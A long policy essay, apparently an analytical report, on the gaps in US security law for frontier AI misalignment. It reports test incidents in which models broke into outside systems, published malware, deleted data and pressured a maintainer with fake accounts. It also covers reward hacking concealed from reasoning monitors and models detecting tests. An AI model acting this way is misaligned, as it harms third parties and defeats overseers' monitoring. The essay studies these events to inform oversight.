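Applying for a licence may be worthwhile even though the company should expect a refusal. The department's regulations require officials who intend to refuse to tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and give it 20 days to respond. This may be the company's surest way to get reasons in writing. It can then appeal within the department to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the export bureau that would have sent the letter. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it.

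The Denver company's due process claim looks stronger than its claim that the department exceeded its powers. Winning on due process would probably get it the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, but not permission to publish. If the important evidence is classified, the judge may read it without the company present. Courts can move fast, as Judge Lin did when she suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 23 days after the formal designation. But the Denver company doesn't have the expensive lawyers or the public trail of hostile posts that Anthropic had.

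A settlement would also be hard for a company that releases its model weights. Anthropic got its models back partly by adding a filter and partly by restricting Mythos 5 to approved customers. People who download weights can remove a filter, and the company can't restrict an open release to approved customers. It would have to retrain the model or keep it closed, which might end its business.

A judge would also hesitate to lift the ban while the case continued, because the weights could not be recalled once published, even if the government turned out to be right. If the company eventually won, newer models might by then have made its own too outdated to be worth publishing.

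## What security law misses: misalignment and other risks without an attacker

The official who phones the Denver company is worried about what someone might do with its model, but a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet, and 15 outside systems installed it. No criminal or foreign army was involved, and Anthropic found out only when it later searched its records.

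Critics see such cases as a blind spot in security law. Their argument has four premises:

1. Officials use security powers because of what a model could do for an adversary.
2. Misalignment concerns what a model tends to do by itself.
3. A test of hacking skill does not measure those tendencies.
4. A check at release comes too late if the company is already using the model internally.

If all four premises are true, a government that relies on security law could approve a misaligned model or never examine it. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) supports the first premise, since its policy is to harden computer systems "against external threats" and its benchmark covers only hacking skill.

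### Capability and propensity

A model's capability for a behaviour is how often it succeeds when someone does everything possible to make it succeed, such as giving it the best instructions and tools and turning off its filters. Its propensity is how often it behaves that way across the situations it meets in use, when nobody has asked it to. For a behaviour *b*:

capability(*b*) = the highest value of P(*b* | *e*) over all methods *e* of drawing the behaviour out

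propensity(*b*) = the sum of *w*(*s*) × P(*b* | *s*) over all situations *s*

Here *w*(*s*) is the share of the model's use that occurs in situation *s*. Capability is therefore a maximum over situations, while propensity is an average weighted by use, so a model's ability to do something doesn't show how likely it is to do it.

Propensity is much harder to test. One successful attack proves that a model can attack, but a thousand uneventful runs don't prove that it won't, because the testers may have left out the situation that prompts it. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model breaks out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A company that then runs the model a million times should expect about 1,000 break-outs.

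Some developers already assess how a model tends to behave separately from what it is able to do. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has one category for "concerning propensities" and another for "dual-use capabilities", which are skills with both harmless and harmful uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures behaviour relevant to malicious use and loss of control, and assesses dangerous skills in a separate section.

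### What the American review tests

The framework for the US government's review is unpublished, so it is not known whether the review tests more than capability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also referred to cyber capabilities, although Axios' account had mentioned national security risks more broadly. CAISI's own tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

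None of these accounts mentions tests for misalignment, but they give too little detail to rule such tests out. The lawsuit over the framework has not settled whether it includes them. The government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asked, "How will the people know that these models have no major misalignment issues?" The public cannot currently learn this from the government's review.

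### Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth and published a much fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The same outside partner had built every exercise. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The filters that normally block hacking requests were off, which is standard in such tests. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models behaved quite differently:

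- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised its mistake.
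- Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. After publishing its malicious package, it used login details from one of the affected systems to enter a security company's database.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It changed its view after restarting the models from points in the original records with some of the evidence altered. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody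 had authorised the attack.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide their actions. This misalignment was limited, but it harmed real companies.

The incidents support the premise that a test of hacking skill does not measure a model's propensity to cause harm. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models are presumably at least as good at hacking, so a skill benchmark would have rated them at least as dangerous. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the later models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were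 simulated.

The measured rate of break-ins also depends heavily on which situations are tested. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six runs with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A tester with only that figure would call the behaviour very rare, even though the 80% figure suggests it is normal for Mythos 5. The two figures could both be true of the same model, because few of the 141,000 runs are likely to have combined an open connection with a puzzle that the model couldn't solve inside the exercise.

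However, Anthropic's own pre-release checks looked for misalignment but gave no warning of anything this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. An alignment test in the government's review might have missed the problem too. This part of the blind-spot argument therefore applies to any law that relies on pre-release tests, including a statute written for AI.

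The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation should replace testing before release as the main control. One reason is that models often suspect they are being tested. Mythos Preview considered that possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, most often in scenarios relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

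Anthropic regularly runs these hacking exercises before release, so Mythos 5 had probably already broken into the security company's database when the Commerce Department forced the model offline on 12 June. If so, officials withdrew the model without knowing about the most worrying thing it had done.

### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had connected its tests to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what attackers could do with the models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. The institute found 19 actions that nobody had approved.

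According to SoftwareSeni, a technology site, the institute had run 122 evaluations on seven models, and the 19 actions came from 10 of those runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

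The testers had made two mistakes. A configuration error had left some tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people to gain access). Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear "that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training".

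UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, reports the results of replaying the worst case. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. The model could evidently recognise the harm, so a test of its knowledge would not have predicted its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

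The institute meant to measure capability and discovered a propensity by accident. This partly supports the case for security work, because ordinary network monitoring caught the misaligned model. But the discovery depended on an open connection that a more cautious tester would have closed.

### Google's reasoning penalty

Officials who wanted to check for misalignment might start with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. An accident at Google involving reward hacking shows how training can make this text misleading. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its trainers' tests but doesn't work.

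Google published its findings in October, alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, it had mistakenly let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
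| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks and thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned, although it comes from one small run.

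OpenAI researchers had reported the same danger in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, they wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour far more accurately than monitoring only its actions, but that models trained directly against their reasoning soon learned to "hide their intent while continuing to misbehave".

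Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that these mistakes make it harder to tell how well aligned current models are. Later models could also inherit the habit if developers train them on the earlier models' reasoning. Redwood concedes that Anthropic doesn't currently rely much on monitoring models' reasoning in its risk reports.

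Hidden reasoning can also arise when nobody penalises the reasoning itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), by researchers at the British institute, used a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the task properly.

No security power applies to any of this, because nobody attacked a computer or exported anything. A benchmark of hacking skill might also give the same score before and after such training. To find the problem, an outsider would need to know how the developer had trained the model, which they couldn't work out from a few weeks of using it.

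### AI research inside a laboratory

A company can use a model internally long before selling it, often to help build the next one. Suppose engineers ask a model to write a test for deception, and to finish quickly, it writes one that almost any model would pass. The engineers then run the test on the model's successor, which passes, so they supervise it less. The first model's shortcut has weakened oversight of the second without any theft, intrusion or release.

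The UK AI Security Institute has examined whether models deliberately sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

The danger depends on how much of the research AI does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in October. AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. But The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A regulator who waits for the next public release may therefore be examining a model that has already shaped its successor.

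Executive Order 14409 barely covers internal use, because it ties the government's access to a planned release. A model that a company never plans to release doesn't reach that stage. For example, Anthropic's research model, which the company describes as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capabilities, broke into outside accounts while it was still internal.

The Commerce Department could use export controls to stop foreign researchers from working with a model's weights, but that would not restrict the research tasks the company gives the model. California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating those tasks, because it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

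### The powers that would have applied

| Case | Closest security power | When it could be used | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's break-ins | Computer-crime law; federal purchasing bans | After the break-in | Prosecution if a person intended the access; removal from government systems |
| The British test | Computer-crime law; the institute's agreements with developers | After the attack | Prosecution on the same condition; an end to the test, but no power over release |
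| Google's reasoning penalty | None | Never | None |
| AI research inside a laboratory | Export controls on foreign staff | At any time, by letter | A licence requirement for access to the weights |
| Biological misuse | Export controls; criminal law | Before or after release | Restrictions on the model; prosecution of the user |
| Harm to a child | None in ordinary cases | Never | None; consumer-protection and negligence law apply instead |

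Prosecutors would struggle with the break-ins because no person seems to have intended them. A purchasing ban is more plausible than a prosecution. In September the appeals court in Washington held that a supply-chain risk does not require bad intent, which could make it easier to exclude a supplier whose model behaves dangerously by accident. But the statute refers to a person who manipulates a product, so the government would still have to connect the model's behaviour to something its developer did.

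The Commerce Department could also send another export letter. Under the military-intelligence rule it used in June, it would have to link the model to a risk of use by foreign forces. A model that attacks a software project by itself does not obviously create that risk.

None of these powers required Anthropic to tell the federal government what had happened. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers incidents during testing. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. A government could hardly have done this from outside, so it depended on Anthropic to do the search and disclose the results.

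Biological misuse fits security law much better because it involves a person with a harmful aim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The order's benchmark does not measure skill in biology, but officials could add one that does. So the order has a gap that security law as a whole could fill.

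A stricter security threshold would not protect children from harms such as a chatbot encouraging a distressed 14-year-old to hurt himself. There is no adversary in such a case, and the model may be old, cheap and bad at hacking.

### Where security and alignment overlap

Security law can do more about misalignment than the blind-spot argument implies, because a misaligned model that can't hack is much less likely to escape. According to xAI's 2025 card, a hypothetical rogue AI would need to be able to manipulate people and break into systems to copy its own weights to another computer. The hacking benchmark therefore measures one of the abilities that contribute to loss of control, and a low score indicates lower risk whatever the model's tendencies.

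Low scores are becoming rare at the frontier, though, as GPT-5.5 and Astra showed. Once every leading model is a skilled hacker, officials can't use the benchmark to tell which of them is likely to attack without instructions. They can still use it to decide which models to check most carefully for misalignment, but they need another way to do the checking. A hacking score may also leave out manipulation, which Mythos 5 used against the software maintainer.

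Protective measures more plausibly work against both dangers. Securing model weights well makes it harder for a spy to steal them and for a model to copy itself out. Limiting access reduces how many people can misuse a model and in how many places it can go wrong. The framework's reported security rules for the 30-day review would help against either danger. Anthropic also treated the two problems together in its response, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

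Anthropic's tests provide some evidence that ordinary security can prevent harm without making the models any less misaligned. The company believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and its new live monitors reliably catch the same behaviour.

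Two results make this less reassuring. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so isolation may fail for the models that most need it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. Measures that limit what a model can access seem more dependable here than measures that rely on the model's account of what it is doing.

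Limits on access can also hinder alignment research. The June export letter interrupted the British institute's tests weeks before the institute discovered how Mythos 5 behaved on the open internet.

UK AISI continued to study misalignment after its name changed to include "security", which is a good reason not to read too much into that word. In February 2026 it announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects with a total of £27 million. An American agency could do similar work under a security mandate if its instructions were broader than those the order gives the NSA.

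A commentary in Semafor is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can certify a model as safe from loss of control, so it is unfair to criticise the American review for not doing so. It suggests that the review's real value is to give the government early knowledge of cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable defence of a modest review, but a test can be useful without certifying anything. The 80% and 30% rates from Anthropic's simulation are uncertain, yet the company could still conclude from them that its newer models were probably less reckless but far from safe.

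The replies show that security law can reduce the damage a misaligned model does, but they are less convincing about how officials would find out that a model is misaligned. After its break-ins, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Executive Order 14409 offers federal officials access to the model but does not mention records of what the model has done.

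## Whether security rules lead to broader AI law or take its place

A broader AI law could give federal officials the records of model behaviour that Executive Order 14409 leaves out. Existing security rules could make such a law more or less likely.

On the stepping-stone view, security rules create offices, tests and habits that a general AI law can build on. An agency that already tests models for hacking ability can add a test for misalignment more easily than a new agency could create one. Companies that routinely show their models to officials have less reason to fight a statute requiring it. On the substitute view, security rules reduce the pressure to legislate. If the Commerce Secretary can take a model offline in an evening, Congress can leave the problem to him, and nobody regulates the risks that involve no attacker.

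If security rules lead to broader AI law, we would expect their offices to outlast the president who set them up, officials to extend the rules to new risks, and later statutes to reuse their tests and thresholds. If security rules take the place of broader law, we would expect them to stay narrow, broader AI bills to stall once the rules are in place, and the government to resist other regulators. Past cases are only a rough test because nobody can know what Congress would have done without the security rules.

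### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and until 1996 exporters generally needed a State Department licence under the regulations that also covered missiles. Software companies could get quick approval only for weak products, usually those with 40-bit keys, so Netscape made a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many as a 40-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the weak browser's encryption in about eight days with his institute's computers.

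The controls were meant to preserve the NSA's ability to read foreign messages, but officials also used them to influence how companies designed their products. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. For the next two years, companies could export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys. Similarly, Anthropic got its models back in June 2026 after changing their safeguards.

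In 1995, Daniel Bernstein also challenged the controls in court on free-speech grounds. He won in the trial court and again before an appeals panel in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again.

From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review. People could publish source code freely if they notified the government. Bernstein's victories had made the old rules harder to defend, but commercial pressure probably mattered more. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were already selling it.

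The stepping-stone view is right that the office would last, since the Commerce Department still reviews some encryption products. But the export controls on encryption never grew into a general law on software security or privacy, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. The substitute view doesn't explain this well either, because Congress did not lose interest. In 1997, House committees approved conflicting versions of one encryption bill. Some would have relaxed the export controls, while the Intelligence Committee's version would have extended controls to encryption sold domestically. None became law, and the executive branch resolved the dispute by changing its own regulations.

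US export controls on encryption mostly handicapped American sellers, because a competent programmer anywhere could write strong encryption. Few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, so controls on closed models could last longer. Models with published weights are more like encryption, especially now that Chinese companies make many of the best ones.

### President Biden's 2023 order

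Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is a closer comparison because it used a security statute on AI developers. The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information from companies, and the order used it to make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department on:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process
- who held the model weights and how they guarded them
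- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Until the department set its own thresholds, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) covered much more than hacking. The dangers that could bring a model within its scope included help with biological or nuclear weapons and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report any tests they had run of a model's ability to copy itself. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, mainly through instructions to federal agencies.

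This shows that a rule based on a security statute can cover loss of control if its drafters want it to, so the narrow hacking benchmark in the 2026 order was a choice. But the 2023 order only required companies to report the results of any safety tests they ran. It didn't require them to run tests, and it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent reporting rule it had proposed. Just Security points out that the revocation discarded tools designed to reveal the kind of risk that alarmed the administration after Mythos. If the reporting duty had survived, Anthropic would probably have had to tell the government about Mythos Preview's hacking results.

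Some of the work outlasted the order. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced days after the order, became CAISI. California adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold, and some of the bills now before Congress use it too. The stepping-stone view predicts offices and habits like these, but the legal duty disappeared.

*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to investigate serious hacks. It was modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is backed by a statute and has lasted for almost 60 years. The cyber board rested only on an executive order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating breaches of American telephone networks.

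### The 2025 order against state AI laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers made another attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. The law firm DWT (2025) stresses that the order did not itself pre-empt any state law. It instead told federal bodies to put pressure on the states:

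- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices would override state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
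- Agencies were to use federal funding, including broadband grants, as leverage.

DWT doubts that much of this would work. The communications regulator has authority over telephone, broadcasting and cable services, and AI is not clearly one of these. A policy statement from the trade regulator can't override state law. An agency's power to attach AI conditions to a grant depends on the statute that authorizes the grant. The order also objected that laws requiring developers to disclose information compel speech, but states can answer that they are regulating product safety.

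The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and Illinois passed its auditing law the following summer. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order still gives some support to the substitute view. American duties to report on loss of control come mainly from state laws. If the administration removed those laws and kept only its hacking review, a company whose model escaped might have no duty to tell any American authority. But the campaign against state laws began months before the Mythos announcement, so the security review can't have caused it. More likely, both reflect the administration's general reluctance to regulate AI.

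### Bills in Congress

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor. Four proposals directly concern loss of control.

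| Proposal | Main sponsors | Last recorded step | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 | Covered, along with "scheming" by models |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Covered |
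| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte and Trahan, with four others | Sent to House committees, July 2026 | Covered, even if nobody is hurt |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Introduced, July 2026 | Covered, except during structured testing |

The Senate bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the risks named in the bill include loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no action on the bill after September 2025. The bill was introduced and stalled before the 2026 security rules existed, so they can't have inspired it and are hard to blame for the delay.

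Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft on 4 June, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the draft combined safety reports, independent verification and whistleblower protection with a three-year pre-emption of state frontier AI laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that it would have given CAISI a statutory basis and made it responsible for licensing outside auditors. As the stepping-stone view predicts, the sponsors were building on an existing office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's federal testing programme would still have been voluntary.

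Safety groups objected to the pre-emption. ArcaMax quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the draft would turn the "current floor" of state law into a "federal ceiling". ArcaMax also reports that the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the pre-emption.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the two representatives introduced the core of their draft as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

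The bill would apply to every company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger companies would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, perhaps five companies. They would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their records, staff and systems. The organisation would assess their internal use of models as well as their releases, and report to the government at least every six months.

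The federal bill would give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed, but the federal bill has no such condition. The Canary Institute interprets the bill as covering any case in which a model breaks out of its test environment. That would include the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off at any moment.

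The most important addition to the June draft is section 8, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold is high because the bill defines catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. An emergency order would have to state the danger and what would end the restriction. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to prove its case.

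Commerce's June letter to Anthropic had almost none of these safeguards. The jailbreak that Amazon found would probably not have met the threshold, since weaker, publicly available models found the same flaws. But under the bill, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. An 18-day shutdown like Fable 5's could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether the statute allowed it.

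Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the export letter, and the Canary Institute suspects that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive. If so, the security rules encouraged broader law partly because legislators objected to them. But the limit applies only when officials cite a catastrophic risk. A Secretary who cited foreign spying could argue that he could still use an export letter, even though the danger was smaller and the company would have less protection.

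The bill has other weaknesses:

- It would pre-empt state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no expiry date. The sponsors' own summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws.
- It drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers.
- It provides no money for the new office, and the official in charge would serve at the Commerce Secretary's pleasure.
- It gives that office no power to demand documents after an incident, although it can receive reports.

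If a court struck down the federal duties, the pre-emption of state law might survive and leave developers with neither state nor federal rules. The Canary Institute says that one sentence linking the pre-emption to the duties could fix this.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and so would base a general safety duty directly on security law. It would give the main role to CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to be able to shut it down, cut off users or suspend individual accounts. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, argues that no current law guarantees that companies can do this.

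The bill defines loss of control more fully than the FRONTIER Act does. Its definition covers a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, for example by interfering with its own monitoring or accessing its own weights. Companies would have 15 days to report such an incident, and the government could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

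However, the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in and Claude's four break-ins all happened during tests. The government could argue that the red-teaming exception requires a "controlled environment", and that a model on the open internet is no longer in one. But the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing", so a company might never have to report the incidents that best illustrate the danger.

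The bill also seems to cover only models that a company offers to outsiders, which would leave out unreleased research models. The emergency power applies only after officials determine that an incident has occurred. This would make sense for most software faults, but it could be too late if a model has already copied its weights elsewhere.

Support for these bills shows that security rules have not ended interest in broader AI law. Obernolte's and Lieu's bills came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in may have helped them more than any security rule did. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Until Congress passes such a standard, the substitute view describes the federal position better, because officials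 have security powers over models but no general safety statute.

### Proposals to repair the security route

Some proposals would keep the current federal review and make it more credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this review because the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centres under long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

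The criteria would help with the worry about favouritism and cost little. The research centres are independent of AI companies and already have secure buildings and staff. But they depend on the Pentagon and other agencies for income, so they may be reluctant to contradict a government that wants to punish a company. Neither change would add a test for misalignment.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, addresses the lack of intermediate remedies. He proposes a statutory agency, built on CAISI, that would match its response to the danger:

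| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order, with a written decision due within 30 days. Three days is too short to examine a model from scratch, but Rasser argues that the agency would only be checking one specific claim, using results from its earlier review of the model. This is convincing for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, which officials could have tried on other models within hours, but less so for a new kind of behaviour that the earlier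 review did not cover.

Critics fear that AI companies would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the current system is easier to capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He would protect the agency with fixed terms for its leaders, public findings and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Money may be the harder problem. By his account, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received a total of roughly $30 million since 2024, while a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year by one estimate.

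All four of Rasser's findings concern misuse or national security. The agency could respond in the same ways to a model that attacks without instructions, but Congress would have to tell it to look for such models.

The mandatory third-party testing that Dario Amodei called for in June would cover four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Of these proposals, his deals most directly with the blind spot in security law. But Anthropic's pre-release tests missed its models' reckless behavior, so mandatory tests would need to continue after release and cover what happens inside the company.

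Regulating developers instead of individual models would let a regulator examine how a company supervises its models, protects their weights, investigates incidents and decides what to use internally. The regulator could then notice a faulty training method or a weakened deception test before anyone planned a release. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would do much of this work, although the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits if they missed a catastrophic risk.

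Regulators would have to decide which developers to cover, and thresholds based on revenue or spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model. The imaginary 20-person company in Denver would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. If it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the bill would not apply to it, so Commerce could not use section 8 to stop it from publishing its weights. Officials who thought the model dangerous would again have to rely on an export letter.
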